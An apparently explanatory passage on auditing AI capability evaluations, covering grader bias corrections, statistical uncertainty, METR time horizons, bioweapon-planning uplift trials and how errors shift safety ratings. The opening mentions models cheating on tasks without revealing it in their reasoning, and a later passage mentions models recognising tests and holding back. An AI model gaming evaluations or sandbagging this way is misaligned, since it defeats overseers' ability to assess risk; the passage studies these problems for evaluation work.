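Cheating is easiest to find in the transcripts of successful attempts, especially on tasks that similar models fail. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes how simple monitoring of models' written reasoning was enough to detect and catalogue cases in METR's own evaluations. Such monitoring can miss cheating that a model does not mention in its reasoning.

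### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Long written answers, such as laboratory protocols, are slow for experts to mark, so developers often use another language model as the grader. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared marks from three models with those of human graders on solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the humans, but it clearly favoured answers from OpenAI's models. Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by a smaller margin of 8.1%, while o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. Newer graders may do better, but a grader that agrees closely with experts overall can still be biased towards the model that a developer is rating.

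If the grader's error rates are known, a reviewer can correct the overall score. Two rates are needed:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the grader fails.

Let *t* be the true success rate. The grader passes a share *t* × sensitivity of all answers correctly. It also wrongly passes a share (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). The observed success rate is the sum of the two:

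observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

observed rate = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 45% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of correct answers is (0.45 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are correct and the grader passes 425 of them. It also passes 25 of the 500 wrong answers, for a total of 450, or 45%. The correction would move the model from below an indicative threshold of 48% to above it.

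The formula dates back to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows that the same grader can overstate a weak model's success rate and understate a strong one's. With the error rates in the example, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is 25%. Below that, the wrong answers it passes outnumber the correct answers it fails, so the score is too high.

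The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. At exactly 1, the grader is equally likely to pass a correct answer and a wrong one, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is 1.1, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that chance or a poor estimate of the grader's errors has distorted the result.

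The formula can also fail when the grader's errors differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. One case with two small models does not show how often such reversals happen, but it is a good reason not to correct a new model's score with error rates measured on its predecessor's answers.

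Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not require estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Experts mark a random sample of the answers, and the reviewer corrects the full score by the average difference between the grader's marks and the experts'. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method. Suppose the grader passes 45% of all answers. In a sample of 200, it passes 88 (44%) and the experts pass 98 (49%). The grader's pass rate is five points too low in the sample, so the corrected score is 50%.

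Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives more precise results than the formula. Lee and colleagues object that, unlike the formula, it becomes biased if the share of correct answers in the expert-marked set differs from that in the full test. A reviewer who has the model's stored answers can avoid this bias by drawing the expert-marked set from them at random, and prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice. The formula is more useful when the expert-marked answers come from elsewhere and the reviewer has reason to believe that the grader treats both sets alike.

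### Validating a grader with expert marks

The sample should include both answers the grader passed and answers it failed, all from the model whose rating is in question. For *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, five people independently marked sample answers that the researchers had written. Such answers are convenient for checking the marking scheme, but a grader may handle a model's real answers differently.

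At least two experts should mark each answer without seeing the grader's mark or knowing which model wrote the answer. Their rate of agreement sets a realistic standard for the grader. *Watson & Holmes* accepted its automated grader because the grader agreed with the human markers almost as well as they agreed with one another. If the experts often disagree, the question or marking scheme may be ambiguous, and the reviewer should fix any ambiguity before concluding that the grader is at fault.

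The reviewer then compares the verdicts and calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, because an overall measure of agreement is not enough. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented example in which experts mark a random 192 of 1,920 answers and their marks correlate with the grader's at about 0.8. But a grader that always gives two points too few can correlate perfectly with the experts and still put a model below a threshold.

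*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a statistical method for finding scoring biases. The method estimates how much a score depends on who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. The demonstration uses simulated data, so it does not indicate how common these biases are.

The number of expert marks needed depends on the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 may need about 200 expert-marked answers to bring the confidence interval below ten percentage points, even with unlimited machine-marked ones. When correct answers are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate sensitivity well. The reviewer can include more of the answers that the grader passed, but must then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

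### Re-scoring stored transcripts

After fixing the grader or answer key, the developer can rescore the stored transcripts. The model's answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the grading. Rescoring is possible even if the developer no longer serves the checkpoint it tested.

Checking a score requires complete records. *ChemArgus* archives every problem, answer, request to the grader and verdict, so a published score can be traced to the points that make it up. Before changing anything, the reviewer should use these records to reproduce the original score. If that fails, the stored files may not be the ones behind the rating, or someone may have changed the scoring without recording it.

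The reviewer should then re-mark every answer with the new grader, including those that originally passed. *SpatialBench* (2025), a paper on a biology benchmark, describes a similar check of both passes and failures in a random sample of transcripts. People should examine the verdicts that change and any that the new grader marks as uncertain. Stored answers from anchor models must be re-marked and checked in the same way, or the new score will not be comparable with the old ones.

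It is best to correct errors without also changing the scoring rule. *ChemArgus*, for instance, gives credit for each correct step, so a model that gets nine of ten equally weighted steps right earns 90% of the points, while under an all-or-nothing rule it would earn none. Both rules are defensible, but an indicative threshold set for one has no clear meaning under the other.

Re-scoring works only if the stored answer contains the evidence the new grader needs. If a coding test requires a function name that the task description didn't mention, the developer can remove that requirement and run the repaired test on the existing code. If the description left out a feature that the task really requires, the model never had a fair chance to build it, so the developer has to correct the description and run the model again. The developer also has to rerun the model after refusals, runs that a broken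 tool cut short, and cheating attempts where it is unclear whether the model could have done the work honestly.

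## Checking the sample of tasks and people

A test with sound tasks and accurate scoring can still lead to the wrong rating, because testers can try only a small sample of the tasks that matter. In an uplift trial, they must also choose a small sample of people and a group to compare them with. A different sample might have put the model on the other side of a threshold.

### How far chance can move a score

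Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. Its standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary from one draw to the next. For questions with only right or wrong answers:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

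A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers drew many sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

On OpenAI's 108 laboratory-protocol questions, o3 originally scored 43% with a standard error of 4.8 points, giving an interval of about 34% to 52%. The median scientist scored 42%, so even before OpenAI removed the contaminated answers, the result could not show whether o3 was better or worse. The standard-error formula becomes unreliable with very few questions. ChatGPT agent answered four of SecureBio's ten literature questions correctly, and the Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples, runs from 17% to 69%.

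These intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. A wrong answer key or a poor harness shifts the whole interval, and adding more questions with the same fault narrows it around the wrong value.

Running the same questions again helps less than adding new ones. Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / runs per question) / number of questions

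Extra runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each of 100 such questions four times instead of once narrows the interval by 29%, while using the same 400 attempts on 400 different questions halves it. Even unlimited reruns of the original 100 would narrow it by only 42%. OpenAI's 30 attempts at one simulated retail network are therefore useful evidence about that network but weak evidence about others.

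Related questions cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. The ordinary formula counts those as separate pieces of evidence. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum over pairs of related questions of the product of their deviations from the average score) / (number of questions)²

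If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, its average score has a higher variance than if the questions were independent. On the DROP benchmark, the standard error that accounted for this clustering was about three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Likewise, a biology test with twenty questions on each of five protocols could be closer to a test of five questions than to one of a hundred.

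When comparing two models, a reviewer should subtract their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this cancels some of the chance variation from the choice of questions. Even so, Miller calculates that a test would need about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, under fairly favourable assumptions. With 198 questions and one run of each, a test could reach that 80% chance only for differences of about 13 points or more.

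### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's published time horizons depend on a sample with few of the long tasks needed to measure the most capable models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer.

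The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model exceeded it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

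METR accounts for related tasks when it calculates the interval around a time horizon. Its suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR simulates new versions of the test by randomly drawing families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, with repeats allowed at every stage. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

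METR's results also illustrate why rerunning the same tasks adds little information. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For two-thirds of these tasks, further attempts would mostly have given METR the same results again.

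The choice of a few tasks can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model's gains over its predecessor on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work.

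*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. This is a fair criticism of the individual horizons. But because both models attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison may show a reliable difference between them even though their intervals overlap. A paired comparison would not help with a fixed threshold, where there is no second model to compare.

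### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% even though the models, their answers and the tasks had not changed.

METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR's software fitted *h* and β to the results but penalized large values of β, a technique known as regularization. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

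A shallow curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon. The model passes most of the short tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. A curve that declines slowly can fit those successes only if it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR made the penalty negligible, so the curves became steeper and strong models' 50% horizons fell. The 80% horizons generally rose, so the same correction made a recent model look less capable by its 50% horizon and more capable by its 80% horizon.

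When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the original estimate. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

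The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the strongest models by around 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its analysis choices. Anyone who uses a horizon as evidence for a rating should record which version of the tasks and analysis produced it, and recalculate the anchor models' horizons whenever either changes.

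### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

Trials with people are expensive, so their samples are usually much smaller. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme.

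The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average and the group with the model 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would create significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

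That caution was justified, because the interval around 2.53 is wide. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe the spread between participants, the 95% interval with nine people per group is roughly 1.8 to 3.7 times. If they are standard errors of the averages, it is roughly 0.8 to 7.6. Both ranges include the limit of 2.8. The uplift is especially sensitive to the control group's score because that score is the denominator. If one of the nine control participants had scored zero instead of 25%, the group's average would have been 22.2% and the uplift about 2.84 times, just over the limit.

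The control group's score also limited the uplift the trial could measure. Because the controls scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced an uplift of only four times, below Anthropic's upper limit of five. A less skilled control group or a harder task would have allowed a higher uplift.

Anthropic calls written trials like this "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. Every participant, including those who used the model, made at least one critical error. The result is therefore better evidence about planning on paper than about making a weapon.

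### A larger trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill directly. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory, using harmless materials in tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

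Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Reclassifying a single participant would change it considerably:

| Change | Completed with models | Completed with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 |
| One more success with models | 5 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.99 |
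| One fewer success with models | 3 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.59 |
| One more success with internet only | 4 of 77 | 6 of 76 | 0.66 |
| One fewer success with internet only | 4 of 77 | 4 of 76 | 0.99 |

With two changes, one more success with models and one fewer without, the ratio would be 1.23 and the models would appear to help.

The researchers had planned for far more successes. Pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot had suggested.

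Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range in which the true value probably lies, according to the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Intermediate steps are a sensible measure when few people finish, because they distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who never starts. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the main measure would have been.

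### Who takes part

The people in a trial should resemble those in the harm scenario. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, partly through universities, and accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had little laboratory experience, but they may have learned faster than the average novice, since those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a norm of 100.

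It is hard to predict how using able students affects the measured uplift. They may manage without a model, which would reduce it, or they may ask better questions and spot more of the model's mistakes, which would increase it. Paid students also lack a real attacker's motive, and a real attacker might work for longer than eight weeks. Anthropic hired its participants through the companies SepalAI and Mercor, and people who take on such work may have more experience with AI than most novices.

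Skill with the models matters too. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those given models never uploaded an image, although models can help interpret photographs of cells or equipment. Some people barely used the models at all. This is the human equivalent of weak elicitation and may hide what a more practised user could do. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

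### Drop-out

When participants leave, the groups may no longer be comparable. Someone who gives up because the model keeps making mistakes is more likely to have been failing than someone who leaves for a new job. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the model group. The main analysis counted them as not completing the work and kept everyone in their original group.

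That choice affected whether one of the results was statistically significant. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that was not quite significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The smaller group may better reflect what committed people can do, but leaving people out weakens the protection that random assignment gives. A reviewer should look at both analyses and find out which the researchers had chosen as the main one before they saw the results.

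### Controls who use AI anyway

Anthropic argues that testers should compare a model's help with the most accessible alternative, the internet. But search engines now include AI answers, and participants can use a chatbot at home. If the control group gets help from AI, the measured uplift shrinks. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, 12.5% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 1.6 times instead of 2.

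Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the devices they provided and told participants not to study at home. Four of the 76 controls still reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. This count relies on people admitting that they broke the rules, so the true number may be higher.

A developer also has to match the control group to its risk threshold. OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to uplift over the tools available in 2021. A study whose control group uses AI search in 2026 could measure how much a new model adds to existing tools, but it would understate the uplift over 2021 tools.

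### Models that change or go out of date

Participants in the laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They therefore did most of the work with older models, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

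Even a developer's own trial may not use the version of the model it releases. Anthropic's trial also covered Claude Sonnet 4 and found an uplift of 1.70 times. But participants used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable, so the released model's uplift was probably higher. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change the model's rating.

### Why no significant difference does not mean safe

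The main result of the laboratory trial was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). A P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. A high P-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. Here the interval for the completion rate runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times.

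A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Using the success rate in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial of this size would therefore miss a near doubling in the number of successful novices almost two times out of three. By the usual formula, 80% power would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

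To support a rating below a threshold, a developer should decide before the trial how much uplift it could accept and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that amount. If the limit were a doubling, neither the main result nor the combined estimate would meet it, because both intervals extend to 2.62. Comparing that figure with Anthropic's slightly higher limit of 2.8 would be misleading, because Anthropic's limit applied to marks for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues measured how many people completed work in a laboratory.

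## Working out whether an error changes the rating

After finding an error, a reviewer works out whether correcting it would move the model across a threshold. This is simple arithmetic when the rating depends on a single test, but it is harder when the developer has weighed several tests together with expert opinion.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 80 cyber tasks and will give it a higher risk rating if it succeeds on at least 50%. The model succeeds on 36 (45%), so it gets the lower rating. After release, engineers check the programs that mark the tasks and find that the programs for 12 tasks are faulty. The model was marked as passing 2 of those tasks and failing 10.

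### How many results would have to change

Before repairing anything, the reviewer can calculate how many failures would have to become successes for the model to reach the threshold:

tasks that must be re-scored = number of tasks × (threshold − observed rate)

Here the margin is 80 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 4 tasks. This is a net figure, so if one success turns out to be a failure, five failures must turn out to be successes to close the margin.

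The reviewer then compares the margin with the number of failed tasks that have the fault. Three such tasks could not have kept the model below 50%, but ten could have. If all 12 faulty tasks were really failures, the model would have 34 successes (42.5%), and if all were successes it would have 46 (57.5%). The threshold lies between these two scores, so the engineers have to re-mark the tasks. The margin also helps the reviewer decide whether an unfinished audit should continue. If engineers had checked 60 tasks and found three wrongly failed ones, they would have to continue, because one more among the remaining 20 would bring the model to 50%.

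Medical researchers use a similar count. Khan, Fonarow and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index*, examined 167 clinical trials that had found no statistically significant effect. In the median trial, changing the outcomes of eight patients would have made the result significant. In 41% of the trials, researchers had lost track of more patients than the number needed to change the result. Khan and colleagues regard that as a reason for scepticism but give no cut-off for a safe margin. A margin of four tasks is also proportionally much smaller in a test of 800 tasks than in a test of 80.

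### Dropping faulty tasks or repairing them

In the example, the engineers repair the 12 checkers and run them on the model's stored answers. Seven of the ten failures turn out to be correct, three are real failures, and both successes stand. The developer could instead have dropped some or all of the faulty tasks, with different results:

| Treatment of the 12 faulty tasks | Successes | Score | 95% interval |
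|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they were | 36 of 80 | 45% | 34.6% to 55.9% |
| Drop all 12 | 34 of 68 | 50% | 38.4% to 61.6% |
| Drop only the 10 the model failed | 36 of 70 | 51.4% | 40.0% to 62.8% |
| Repair and re-score all 12 | 43 of 80 | 53.75% | 42.9% to 64.3% |

Dropping all 12 faulty tasks gives a lower score than repairing them because the model actually solved 9 of the 12 (75%), compared with half of the other 68. If the faulty tasks had been unusually hard for it, dropping them would have made the score too high. Dropping tasks also changes the test that the developer set the threshold for. Repair avoids both problems, so it is the better choice when the stored answers allow it.

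Some tasks have to be removed because they can't yield a fair result, for example when the question is ambiguous. *RePOPE* (2025) revised a set of yes-or-no questions about images by both correcting wrong answers and removing ambiguous questions. Some models near the top of the original ranking fell to the bottom.

Errors can matter even if dropping the faulty test items leaves the result unchanged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image classifiers by how often the correct label was among their five best guesses. Removing mislabelled images did not change the ranking. But on the images whose labels could be corrected, the ranking changed drastically when the researchers corrected the labels.

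Dropping only the tasks a model failed biases the result upwards, because removing a failure raises the success rate even if the failure was real, as three of the ten were. A developer could instead drop only the two faulty tasks that the model passed, which would leave 34 successes out of 78 (43.6%). The developer could therefore put the model on either side of the threshold by choosing which faulty tasks to drop. It should drop tasks because they are faulty, regardless of whether the model passed them.

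The bias can arise without bad intent, because a model's failures are a good place to look for errors in an evaluation. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. About 11% of the images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

A high rate of labeling errors can have little effect on a score. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models against the objects people found in those images changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point. These figures apply to image classifiers, but any reviewer has to re-score the answers to learn how much the errors matter.

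A developer that has rechecked only the failures can still report what it found. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a medical test, investigated only the samples on which the test and the reference method disagreed, and reported the findings without using them to recalculate the test's accuracy. In the 80-task example, the developer could act before finishing the full recheck. Once it knows that seven answers marked as failures were correct, the model has at least 41 successes, even if both of the passes with faulty checkers turn out to be wrong.

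### What 80 tasks can establish

The table uses Wilson intervals, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

Both the original interval and the corrected one include 50%. With 80 tasks, the whole interval lies below 50% only if the model succeeds on 31 or fewer, and above 50% only if it succeeds on 49 or more. This test alone therefore could not firmly support a rating with either 36 or 43 successes, so the lower rating was already weakly supported before anyone found the faulty checkers.

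The developer should still not dismiss the correction as within the margin of error, because the seven wrong marks are a known mistake, not chance variation. If all true success rates were equally likely before the test, the correction raises the probability that the model's rate is at least 50% from about 19% to about 75%.

The effect on the rating depends on the developer's rule:

- If the rule uses the score alone, the correction raises the rating.
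- If the developer has to rule out the threshold to justify the lower rating, the model should have had a precautionary rating from the start.
- If the developer raises a rating only on firm proof, the rating stays the same. Such a rule is risky, because a developer could avoid a higher rating by using a small test.

### Ratings that rest on several tests

When a rating rests on several tests, the reviewer can set aside the faulty one and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. Suppose the invented developer applies the higher rating when a model reaches the threshold on three of five tests, a kind of rule that McCaslin and colleagues mention in their reporting standard. If the model has reached the threshold on two other tests, correcting the 80-task test raises the rating. If it has reached the threshold on only one other, the rating stays the same, but correcting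 one more error of this kind would raise it.

Most ratings do not follow such a rule, so the reviewer has to find out which evidence the conclusion depends on. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, that conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses that people saw when working with the models, including poor strategic judgement and poorly calibrated technical guidance. If the review is right, a broken automated test would matter much less than a flaw in how Anthropic ran the sessions with people.

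A rating can also depend on another model's rating. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A fault that lowered both models' scores equally would not change which model scored higher. But if Anthropic found that it had rated Mythos 5 too low, the comparison would no longer show that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold.

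Errors that hide ability most weaken an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that such an argument mainly involves justifying the thresholds and showing that the capability tests are valid. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an invented company and finds many doubts that would defeat an argument based on inability alone. The doubts matter less there because the company's case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. Similarly, if OpenAI already rates a model High in biology, finding that its biology score was too low cannot change that rating unless the corrected score puts the model near Critical.

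An error can remove the evidence for a lower rating without showing that the higher one is correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes doubts about the quality of evidence from evidence that a claim is false. In the 80-task example, the faulty checkers cast doubt on the evidence that the model was below the threshold, while the 43 successes are evidence that it was at or above it.

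McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an easy multiple-choice test on which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them. If a correction raised the score from 58% to 62%, the developer would lose its strong evidence that the model lacks these skills and gain only minor evidence that it has them. This would justify further testing or a precautionary rating, but not an announcement that the model had crossed the threshold.

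### Tests that share a fault

Several low scores provide less reassurance if the same fault could have caused them all. The tests may share a grader or a harness, or the model may recognise all of them as tests and hold back. Barrett and colleagues use a standard result from probability to describe how much a second piece of evidence adds:

new confidence = old confidence × (probability of the second result if the claim is true ÷ overall probability of the second result)

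Suppose that after one low score, a reviewer is 70% confident that a model lacks an ability. Suppose also that, given the first result, a model without the ability would get a low score on a second test 90% of the time, and a capable model would do so 30% of the time. A second low score then raises the reviewer's confidence to 87.5%. If the tests share a faulty checker, so that a capable model would get a second low score 80% of the time, confidence rises only to about 72%.

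The effect of an error also depends on the structure of the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues studied part of a cyber safety case in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component. If an error reduced confidence in one of them to 70%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 67%. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim could make the argument less vulnerable to such an error. Because the starting probabilities are judgements, these calculations are better for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether a model is safe.

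### When judgement can absorb any correction

A developer that makes a holistic judgement, as OpenAI does, can respond to almost any correction by saying that the other evidence was enough. Outsiders cannot check this claim if the developer never stated in the system card how much the faulty test counted. Barrett and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, because developers who assess their own systems may set out to show that those systems are safe.

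A developer can use its judgement to change a rating as well as to keep it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cyber evaluations. It could also have used its judgement to leave the assessment unchanged.

Developers can best answer the objection by writing down beforehand how much weight each test will carry. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain how much each evaluation contributed to the conclusion and which results would have changed it. For full credit, developers must also say whether they registered these interpretations in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. They can still change their minds, but they should say so.

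In the invented example, the developer might have recorded that the 80-task test was its main evidence and that it would raise the rating if the model succeeded on at least 50% of the tasks. With 43 successes, the developer would then have to raise the rating or explain publicly why it was departing from its own rule. A developer could try to stay free to choose the rating by giving every test a low weight, but readers would then see that it had no strong evidence for the lower rating.

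Setting weights in advance is not enough, because a fault may also change how much a test should count. After finding 12 bad checkers, the developer might reasonably trust the other 68 less. It should therefore also decide in advance what to do if an important test is faulty. For example, it could commit to repairing and re-scoring the test under the original rule, and to treating the threshold as not ruled out until then.

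## Telling a flawed test from a real change in risk

A model's score can rise after release because the old test was faulty or because the developer has updated the model, and both can happen within a few months. Testers may also have found a way to bring out a capability the model already had. The cause determines how long the higher risk has existed. Users have had access to the capability since release if the test was faulty, but only since the update if an update added it.

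A reviewer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Establish which checkpoint the developer tested, which one it now serves, and the configuration of each.
2. Run the stored original on the old test and on the corrected one.
3. Run the served version on both tests.
4. Run anchor models on both tests.
5. Compare the results with unrelated tests of the same capability.
6. Look at safeguards, tools, computing budget and actual misuse.

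Safeguards and misuse come last because they can change the risk while the model's capability stays the same. A reviewer who starts with them may mistake a weaker filter for a more capable model.

### Which version and which configuration

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier version remained in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls these the July and August versions, after their months of release. A score labeled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could belong to either version.

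OpenAI rated both versions High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. But the evidence for the August version varied by area. OpenAI ran biology tests on the August version itself. For cybersecurity, it tested a near-final checkpoint and reported no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between that checkpoint and the released model. It ran no self-improvement tests on the August version, because that version performed similarly to the July version on several general tests.

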